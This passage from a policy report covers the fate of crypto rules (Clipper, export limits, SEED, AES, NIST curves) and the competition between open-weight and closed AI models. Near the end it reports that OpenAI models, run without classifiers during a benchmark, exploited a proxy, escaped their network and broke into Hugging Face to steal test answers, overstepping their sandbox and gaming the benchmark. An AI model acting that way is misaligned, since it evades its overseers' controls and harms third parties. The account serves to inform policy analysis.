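3. The chip sent a "law enforcement access field" along with the call. It contained the chip's serial number and the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key.
4. Police with a court order could read the serial number, collect both parts of the permanent key, recover the session key and listen to both speakers.

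A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid field, so users could not simply leave the field out. Blaze found that this protection was weak. The field had 128 bits: 32 for the serial number, 80 for the session key and 16 for a checksum, a short number used to detect errors and forgeries. The receiving chip did not have the sending chip's permanent key, so it could test only the checksum, which has 65,536 possible values.

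A caller who wanted to evade the police could therefore feed made-up fields to his own chip until it accepted one, then send that field with his call. Finding one would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The other phone would work normally, but the police would recover nothing useful. Blaze discovered this using a card that the NSA had given him, with its permission to publish, and the New York Times reported it on its front page in 1994.

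Clipper sold badly. Its use was voluntary even for federal agencies. The National Research Council reported that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices by early 1996, but that total covers four models, some without Clipper. The Clipper-only model had gone mainly to government customers. A 1993 government memo, published by the privacy group EPIC (1993), put the cost of buying 9,000 devices at about $9 million, so private demand was probably tiny.

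Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw he found. Criminals had little reason to buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies. Encryption was also becoming nearly free software, while Clipper required expensive hardware. Officials tried to revive the idea under the name "key recovery" and gave up by the end of the decade.

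Encryption initially hindered the police less than they had feared. According to Blaze, American investigators encountered it in six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence. They could usually find an unencrypted copy on somebody's computer. Those figures predate the encrypted messaging apps that billions of people now use.

### Export limits and the weak modes they left behind

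The government tried to persuade companies to adopt Clipper mainly through its control over exports. American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to send it abroad. Clipper products were to be freely exportable. Companies that wanted to sell ordinary encryption abroad usually shipped weakened versions, with 40-bit keys for the data and 512-bit keys for RSA, a method of sending the session key. RSA keys have to be longer because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key.

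The US government loosened its encryption export controls in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it relaxed the limits on 56-bit encryption in 1998, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The new rules appeared on 14 January 2000. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) write that the computer industry saw them as a victory. But the government kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armies.

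By then the weak export modes were part of web software around the world. A browser and a server start each connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support, and many server operators left the export modes on so that old browsers could still connect. Fifteen years later, researchers found two ways to force modern browsers to use these modes.

Researchers announced the first attack, FREAK, on 3 March 2015. An attacker between the browser and the server alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for an export-grade key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this weak key, which they had not asked for. The server typically used the same key until it restarted, so an attacker who broke the key once could read many visitors' traffic. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the key of the NSA's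 own website for about $100. This let them insert content into the site but not enter the agency's network.

The second attack, Logjam, became public in May and exploits a flaw in the web's encryption protocol itself. The server signs the numbers it sends for the key exchange, but Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that the signature does not show which method the server has chosen, so the browser accepts export-grade numbers as ordinary ones. The exchange's security depends on a large prime number, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one, which came with the Apache server software. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

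Two teams scanned the internet to see how many servers still accepted the weak methods. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) tracked FREAK on a website they updated daily, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) published the figures for Logjam.

| Servers using encrypted web connections | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, about 10 March 2015 | Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
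| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | not given |

Logjam also affected 14.8 per cent of the mail servers that offered encryption. These figures are shares of servers that an attacker could have exploited, and the scans do not show whether anyone did. The rule was meant to keep foreigners' encryption weak, but it also endangered American institutions. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the popular sites still exposed to FREAK on 10 March.

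Operators who left the weak methods enabled noticed no harm, and the government did not assign anyone to remove them when it dropped the rule. After researchers demonstrated an attack, the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates fell by more than four-fifths in a week.

### South Korea's cipher and its plug-in

South Korea's banks wanted to offer online banking in the late 1990s, but the browsers that American companies could export had only 40-bit encryption. In 1998 a Korean government agency developed a 128-bit cipher, SEED. A 1999 law on digital signatures set up a national system of certificates, and by the end of 2000 twenty banks were using it to offer online services. The government later made these certificates compulsory for online banking.

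Standard browsers did not support the Korean system, so each bank gave customers its own security plug-in. A customer passed an identity check, received a certificate from a government-approved authority and stored it on her hard disk or a USB stick. She then installed the bank's plug-in, usually built with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a website run a program on the visitor's computer. ActiveX worked only in Internet Explorer, and Kim, Huh and Anderson note in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* that almost everyone in the country used that browser as a result.

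American companies could export strong encryption from 2000, so Korea no longer needed its own cipher, SEED, but the rule and the plug-ins stayed. Browser support for SEED would not have been enough to replace the plug-ins. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, added basic support for the cipher, but its developers' notes, *PSM/Korean Financial Transactions*, describe a major bank that still used its own ActiveX program to encrypt customers' data.

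The arrangement also weakened security, because customers got used to approving any program a website asked them to install. In 2009 an attack crippled more than 80,000 Korean computers, and The Korea Times (2010) reported that ActiveX had given criminals an easy way to spread the software behind such attacks. By then the government was admitting that the framework had been a mistake, according to *Non-MS tools to be used for e-banking* (Kim, 2010). Regulators announced plans to allow other methods, and Woori Bank gained 40,000 customers within about a month of launching a more flexible service.

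Still, the certificates were hard to give up. The approved authorities had issued more than 35 million of them by 2016, according to Standards University, an educational site about technical standards. South Korea ended their privileged legal status only in December 2020.

SEED's designers published the cipher, cryptographers found no practical way to break it, and ISO included it among its standard ciphers. But few people outside Korea had a reason to use it, because every browser soon supported another 128-bit cipher.

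### The AES contest

The American government's Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, replaced DES, a standard from the 1970s with a 56-bit key. IBM had designed DES with advice from the NSA, and because neither fully explained the design, many researchers suspected a hidden weakness. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

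NIST, the Commerce Department agency that had also issued the OSI purchasing rule, invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement. Each cipher had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks, support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and come with a written justification of its design. The winner had to be free to use worldwide. Fifteen candidates from twelve countries qualified in August 1998, and the entrants spent two years trying to break one another's ciphers. At the first conference, researchers in the audience found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's cipher while its designers were still presenting it.

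NIST narrowed the field to five ciphers in 1999 and held a final conference in April 2000. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got the most support in a vote of those present. NIST chose it that October and published it as the American standard in November 2001. The NSA, whose own cipher had gone into Clipper, later approved the Belgian design for secret American documents.

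AES is now the world's most widely used symmetric cipher, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. It scrambles the data 10 to 14 times, depending on the length of the key, and cryptographers still attack shortened versions to learn how much safety margin is left. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack of this type, which does not affect any system in use.

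The United States kept much of the control over the AES contest, since an American agency, NIST, wrote the requirements and picked the winner. But no foreign government had to accept AES, and companies could use it free of charge without trusting NIST, because hundreds of outside experts had publicly tried to break the candidate ciphers. The timing also helped, as NIST chose the winner nine months after Washington relaxed its export rules, which let software makers put the same strong cipher into products for every country.

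### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The Orange Book, nicknamed for its cover, was an American system for rating how far a buyer could trust a computer with secrets. The Defense Department published it in 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Class D, the lowest of its seven classes, was for systems that failed to reach a higher one. A C2 system made each user log in individually and recorded what they did. A B1 system also labelled documents by level of secrecy and kept a person cleared for "confidential" from opening anything marked "secret". For A1, the maker had to give a formal, mathematical account of the system's security design.

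The NSA's evaluations often took years, and some products were out of date by the time they were rated. The Orange Book also suited armies better than businesses. A bank usually cares more about who can alter an account than about who can read a memo. The book also barely covered networked computers. Each of its classes tied a set of features to a level of testing, so a maker could not earn a higher rating for a simple product by having it tested more thoroughly.

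In the early 1990s Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands published joint criteria that rated features and testing separately, and Canada wrote its own. A company that sold to several governments faced several evaluations of the same product. The United States, Canada and the four European countries agreed to merge their systems and released the first version of the Common Criteria in 1996. ISO adopted it as an international standard in 1999.

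Under the Common Criteria, a product's maker or a group of buyers writes down what the product should protect against. A licensed laboratory tests the product at one of seven levels of thoroughness, and a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates up to a fairly low level of testing. China is not one of them, but it adopted a translation of the ISO version of the criteria as its national standard.

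Critics of the Common Criteria object that a product's maker pays the laboratory that tests it and often defines the threats itself. Windows 2000 received a fairly high rating in 2002, but Microsoft kept fixing serious flaws in it for years. The Common Criteria also no longer require many of the specific protections that the Orange Book did. They spread the American practice of independent testing before a government buys a product, but each buyer now decides what to test for.

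### The price of unexplained numbers

The US government was much less open about elliptic curves than it was in the AES contest. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which is used to sign messages and agree on keys, depends on constants in an equation. To choose a constant, someone picks an arbitrary number called a seed and puts it through a hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the constant came from the seed. But if the person who picked the seed knew of a secret weakness in some curves, they could have tried vast numbers of seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve.

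In 2000 NIST published a set of curves whose seeds came from the NSA without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas could not remember the exact words, and he died in 2023. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, then offered a reward for the answer.

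On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. They came from an ordinary random number generator, which the programmer had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that he wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the result. The seed for P-256, the most common curve, comes from a clock time of 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997.

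The discovery makes deliberate tampering very unlikely. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how the NSA could have reached a small class of weak curves by choosing among about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds. Even if the NSA could pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had only about a billion options (2<sup>30</sup>), about a trillionth of the number needed.

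Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of RSA accused the NSA in the early 1990s of putting a back door into a rival signature method. RSA was patented, so some of its supporters had money at stake. But in 2013, documents that Edward Snowden leaked strengthened an older suspicion that the NSA had put a back door into a different NIST standard, a random number generator called Dual EC, and NIST withdrew it.

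This distrust made good advice less effective. The NSA recommended moving to elliptic curves, which protect against the method behind Logjam. Freedom to Tinker (2015), a Princeton technology policy blog, observed that people tended to ignore such recommendations when the agency gave no explicit reasons, and that security experts hesitated to take its word after the apparent tampering with standards. Independent researchers, including Adrian and colleagues, also recommended the move.

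The harm is easy to exaggerate, because the curves spread anyway. The signature method that uses them is the most widely used of its kind, and both Anthropic and Valsorda say that most experts already trusted it. The main harm was lost public confidence and the time people spent on the question. Some engineers designed alternatives with constants that left no room for suspicion. In 2005, for example, a group called Brainpool derived its seeds from the digits of π and e. The NSA could easily have done the same in 1997.

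### What separates the four fates

The seven cases fall into four groups: rules that people kept, rules that people abandoned, rules that remained as a hazard, and rules that the world adopted after their makers opened them to others.

| Case | Whom it mainly protected | What outsiders could examine | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificates | Users of websites | The whole standard | Kept |
| NIST's elliptic curves | Users | The numbers, but not their origin | Kept, under suspicion |
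| Clipper | The public, through police wiretaps | Very little | Abandoned |
| Export limits | American intelligence gathering | The rules and the weak methods | Left behind as a hazard |
| SEED and the bank plug-ins | Bank customers | The cipher, but not all of the banks' protocols | Left behind as a hazard, then abandoned |
| AES | Users | The design and the contest | Opened and adopted |
| Orange Book | Government buyers | The criteria | Opened and adopted |

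The clearest difference between the rules that succeeded and those that failed is whether a rule protected the people who had to follow it. Someone who uses AES or checks a certificate is safer, no matter who devised the method. Someone who bought a Clipper phone paid more for a phone the police could tap, and as long as other phones were available, most of the people the police wanted to listen to would choose those instead.

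Openness did more to help a rule spread abroad than to help it survive. SEED was a published cipher, but it saw little use outside Korea because AES did the same job everywhere. The NIST curves spread because they were free and useful, even without an explanation of how their seeds were chosen. But foreign governments had little reason to adopt the Orange Book, a rating system that only the NSA could administer, and it spread abroad only after other countries had helped to rewrite it.

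Hazards arose where a rule was built into software that others depended on. Server operators and banks had reason to keep their systems compatible with the rest, so the weak methods and plug-ins stayed in use after they no longer served their purpose. The same inertia kept X.509 in place, and it preserves good and bad rules equally well.

These cases provide less evidence about what happens to a country's rules after it loses its lead. Only X.509 came from a technology that lost. AES and the Common Criteria spread around 2000, when American companies dominated software, so American influence may have helped even though foreigners designed AES and helped write the Common Criteria. But a lead was not enough on its own, since the same government backed Clipper, which failed in the same period.

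These cases are also a warning for AI safety. Many AI safety practices protect third parties, such as the possible victims of a pathogen, by limiting what users can do. Unlike AES and X.509, Clipper and the export limits also restricted users for the sake of others, and by the end of 2000 the government had abandoned Clipper and most of the export limits.

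## Can open-weight models displace the leading closed ones?

Clipper failed partly because buyers could choose another phone. People who dislike a closed AI model's price or restrictions can also go elsewhere. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from dozens of companies, open-weight models handled 78 per cent of the traffic in late November 2026, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. But customers there still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Open-weight models have displaced closed ones in much of the cheap, high-volume work, but not in most of the work that customers will pay a lot for.

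### What the adoption figures count

Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from its site in the year to March 2026, more than any other country's. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) put the Chinese share at about 56 per cent between November 2023 and March 2026, with 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads going to Chinese models and 723 million to American ones. They count only about 1,500 language models from prominent developers, whereas Hugging Face counts everything on its site, including the work of individuals with no clear home country.

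Other download totals are larger. In August 2026 Alibaba said its Qwen models alone had passed 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) described this as a six-month figure, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives it as a running total across all platforms. Hugging Face allows a like-for-like comparison, and by then Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads there in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) repeats a People's Daily total of more than 10 billion for all Chinese open-weight models.

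Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so none of these figures shows how many people use a model. A company whose test system fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads it once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds one. Lambert and Brand accept that automatic downloads inflate the totals, especially for small models, but find that the other usage data show the same trend.

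Most open-weight downloads are of models far too small to compete with Claude or GPT. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, a size that suits search and document tagging. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that alarmed Washington in July, has 2.8 trillion, nearly 7,000 times as many.

OpenRouter measures use more directly by counting tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. Mozilla's figure of seven Chinese models among the ten busiest in August comes from this marketplace. The number varies by week, and Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) counted six for 3 to 9 August, when Chinese models processed 34 trillion tokens and American ones 9 trillion.

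But OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the data leave out developers' own services, the big cloud companies, consumer apps, and models that organisations run themselves. They do not count a question typed into ChatGPT or a hospital's use of Qwen on its own computers.

Token counts also give a lot of weight to AI agents, because agents reread their files and earlier steps each time they act. In October the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for one from a person. By November agents accounted for 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21 per cent of its requests.

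Neither source explains why people choose a model. Many African developers have moved from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones, but Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that they are choosing on cost and fit, not because the models are Chinese. Her example is Sunflower, a Ugandan model for local languages. Its developer built it on the Chinese model Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train, needed less computing power and fitted on phones. They could also learn to handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read.

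### Who gets paid

Closed models account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter but only about a quarter of tokens, so their tokens cost roughly eight to ten times as much on average as those from open-weight models. Total spending grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, while the average price of a token fell by 84 per cent. Closed-model companies can therefore lose a large share of the traffic and still earn more.

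Yicai Global acknowledges that Chinese developers have struggled to turn traffic into income, because customers with valuable tasks still pay for foreign models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts a similar split, with open models taking more of the repetitive automation work, while closed-model companies may keep an edge by training directly on feedback from their users.

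Developers of open-weight models need income too. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how two of them get it. Alibaba uses Qwen to draw customers to its cloud service, which now helps justify about $17 billion a year in infrastructure spending. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that host the model to negotiate a separate agreement, and sales of Moonshot's own paid service have reportedly tripled since the release.

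Some developers may decide that their best models are too valuable to give away. In July Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Bloomberg reported that in mid-November the company launched Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, without releasing the weights. One model is not enough to establish a trend, and Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks earlier. But only a few companies can afford to train open-weight models near the frontier, so the supply could shrink quickly if some of them followed Alibaba.

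### How far behind open-weight models are

The most detailed comparison concerns hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well.

The evaluation gave the models 70 tasks in areas such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. An estimated 18 tasks needed only a general technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro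 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also had the models attack simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

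These results put the open-weight models four to seven months behind. In the institute's internal tests from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

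AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the results on the 70 tasks because it used only a few networks. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks had no defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not tune them to get the best results.

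The study also cannot show whether open-weight models will catch up with later closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. When progress is this fast, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

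Other comparisons use different tests and get different gaps. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to the newer GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight with private questions. Mozilla estimates how long a task open and closed models can complete, and Raschka uses an index of general ability.

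| Test | How far the best open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|
| British hacking tests, models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| British hacking tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Length of task, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Index of general ability, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
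| Index of general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The private benchmarks are probably a better guide than the public ones, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. They suggest that open-weight models are further behind than the headline figures imply. GLM-5.3's gap is wider than the gap the British institute found for GLM-5.2 on the 70 tasks, which could mean that closed models pulled ahead again after April. But the two gaps were measured with different tests, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

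Raschka's two figures describe the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the day its weights came out, it equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. The gap grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears, and none did in the next 29 days, so it reached 93 days. Earlier gaps at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

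Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in under a year. But in Raschka's record the gap was no smaller in July 2026 than two years earlier, which gives little reason to expect that.

### Switching is easy

For many buyers, the gap between open and closed models doesn't matter. Mozilla finds that either kind can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, so the cheaper one is the obvious choice.

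OSI could not catch up with TCP/IP partly because more people were already on the internet. AI models have little protection of this kind, because their users gain almost nothing from one another. A translator who uses Claude, for example, is hardly better off when her neighbour uses it too.

Suppose a company uses AI to sort invoices and to look for errors in a chip design. A closed model costs $4 per job and an open-weight model costs $0.50. Both sort invoices well enough to be worth $10 per job, so the open-weight model is the better choice, with a net value of $9.50 against $6. On the chip design, the closed model's work is worth $100 and the open-weight model's $80, so the closed model is better, with a net value of $96 against $79.50. The company can use both, and it doesn't need to know what other companies have chosen.

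Market shares among open models change quickly. Lambert and Brand, who count only the ten most used open models each month, put Meta's share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic at 37.4 per cent in January 2025 and zero a year later. The lead then passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and later launches from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the ranking again (Tunguz, 2025 and later posts). Interest in a new open model on Hugging Face lasts about six weeks on average.

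American models can gain share just as quickly. In the week of 3 to 9 August, their traffic on OpenRouter more than doubled, while Chinese models' traffic rose by 22 per cent. In the week to 22 November, among the nine most used models, traffic rose by almost 30 per cent for the American ones and fell by 7 per cent for the Chinese ones, though the Chinese models still had nearly six times as much traffic.

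Some customers do stay. In 2025 most models lost 60 to 70 per cent of their users within a month, but Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40 to 50 per cent, according to Tunguz. He thinks many scientists still use OpenAI's models because they got into the habit early. Developers who adapt an open-weight model would also lose that work if they switched, which may explain why Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new adaptations on Hugging Face despite few releases. These ties are much weaker than those that held people to a telephone network.

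Because customers can switch models easily, developers are under pressure to weaken or remove any protection that customers find annoying. For the same reason, a country whose models are popular this year may lose its position before foreign users get used to its rules.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model. The next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated its safety controls. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's protections.

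Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic had no practical way to sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company called the order disproportionate. By several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

The shutdown lasted several weeks, according to *The war between competing AI models* (Ma, 2026), and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public at the start of September.

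OpenRouter's data show no clear shift in use caused by the order. By 22 November, Chinese models had led its weekly traffic for 30 weeks in a row, so their lead began around the start of May, about six weeks before the order. Tunguz put open-weight models at 69 per cent of the traffic in June, and their share was 73 per cent by early November, so most of the year's rise came before the summer. Fable 5 was only three days old at the time of the order, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

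The order may have mattered more to governments and large companies, which plan years ahead and whose own installations don't appear in OpenRouter's data. Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) reported the European reaction the next day. A safety measure that cuts off law-abiding foreigners gives them a reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

### Linux, video recorders and Huawei

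Supporters of open weights often compare them with open-source software. According to the open letter that Nvidia's chief executive led in July, such software lowered costs from the 1980s on and gave American engineers a shared foundation. The best-known example is Linux, a free operating system that thousands of programmers maintain and that runs much of the internet.

Open-weight models resemble Linux in price and in the freedom to adapt them, but they differ in how the next version gets made. Linux programmers have the full source code, and one company's improvements can go into the version that everyone uses. If a contributor leaves, the others carry on. An open-weight model is released already trained, without the recipe for its training data, and the thousands of adaptations that people make do not combine into its successor. When Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, outsiders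 could keep adapting older Qwen models but could not build the new one.

According to Ma, Deutsche Bank analyst Adrian Cox recalled the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. Many people thought Betamax was better, but JVC licensed VHS widely and it became the standard. Open-weight models could likewise win by being cheap, common and good enough. But VHS tapes did not play in Betamax machines, so film rental shops had reason to stock the more popular format. AI models are easier to use side by side, since a company can send the same question to two of them and compare the answers. Cox expects open and closed models to coexist, as Apple's phones do with Google's Android. AI users have to commit even less than phone users do, because few people carry two phones, while many developers use several models in one program.

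People in Washington usually compare Chinese models to Huawei, the Chinese company that sold telephone equipment to much of the world. Seven senators made the comparison when they asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise the models. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks they apply it to the wrong part of the technology. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, then had to add another $3 billion as costs rose, and the work is still unfinished six years later. Once people have copied an open-weight model, a government cannot remove every copy and the supplier cannot switch the copies off.

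She thinks the comparison does hold for the chips, cloud services, training and loans that surround the model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. Countries that adopt a Chinese model will also want its next version, which Chinese companies may not publish.

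*What Telecoms Can Teach AI About Openness* (Lema, 2026) finds a similar split within telecommunications. Engineers who wanted an open network largely won on the fixed internet, while telephone companies kept control of mobile radio. In the same way, open weights may not give users a free choice of chips or cloud services.

Sharma considers the dependence on Chinese models shallow for now, because a ministry that can move to an American model next quarter is not locked in. Several of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. She would watch whether they stop mixing them, and whether local engineers and tools build up around Chinese models faster than users can leave.

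## Which AI safety practices survive when weights spread

A customer who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one immediately loses some protections and keeps others, depending on where the developer put them. Monitoring runs on the developer's servers, so it doesn't carry over to downloaded copies. Refusal training and data filtering shape the weights, so every downloaded copy starts out with them. Companies test models and publish thresholds before release, and they will continue for as long as they have reason to.

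| Practice | Where it operates | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, usage filters, account bans | Developer's servers | Lost for anyone who runs their own copy, though a hosting company can add its own |
| Withdrawing or correcting a model | Developer's servers | Lost |
| Refusal training | Weights | Comes with every copy, but is cheap to remove |
| Filtering the training data | Weights | Comes with every copy, and takes more effort to reverse |
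| Testing before release | Company | Still possible, but a fault found later is in every copy |
| Published thresholds and reports | Company | Still possible, if the company wants to |

### Protections on the developer's servers

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines faces no classifier, leaves no record with the developer and has no account to lose.

In issue 465 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark writes that most thinking about AI policy and safety assumes a small number of companies whose services offer a place to intervene. He thinks publishing the weights of a model as strong as Kimi K3 changes this completely. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but supporters of open weights such as Stoica start from much the same premise.

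Developers also lose the ability to withdraw a model once its weights spread. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company was able to deactivate and encrypt the unreleased prototype involved, and bar its own researchers from using it, because it held every copy.

Hosting companies can restore some of this control. Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its servers, and that company can filter requests just as OpenAI does. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could use that agreement to insist on filters. But the licence conditions that TechInformed describes concern commercial hosting and branding, and do not apply to organisations that use the model only internally.

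Those organisations can do the monitoring themselves. TechInformed cites guidance on AI agents from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends deciding who approves an agent's access, who watches what it does and who can stop it before connecting it to real data. A hospital that follows this advice can monitor an agent and withdraw it from use, but a criminal gang has no reason to follow it.

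Filters on closed models may also limit what open-weight models learn. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests these filters as an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a lab that copied Fable through the public service would have collected few examples of that skill. The explanation is plausible but rests on an accusation, and Chinese labs have other ways to teach hacking. Within a month, Z.ai had a model that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared with the best American ones.

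### The Hugging Face break-in

Strict filters can also send law-abiding customers to a competitor. The July break-in is the best-documented case, because both companies published accounts of it.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. To find the upper limit of their ability, it ran them without the classifiers that normally block such work and with reduced refusals of hacking requests. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through a proxy server that fetched packages for them.

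1. The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get into OpenAI's research network.
2. They moved from one computer to another until they reached one with internet access.
3. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark.
4. They attacked it with a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face, the dataset used two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data to run code on the company's servers.
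5. Over a weekend, they collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed. The agent ran every potentially destructive cloud command as a simulation. It was looking for test answers and wasn't trying to do damage.

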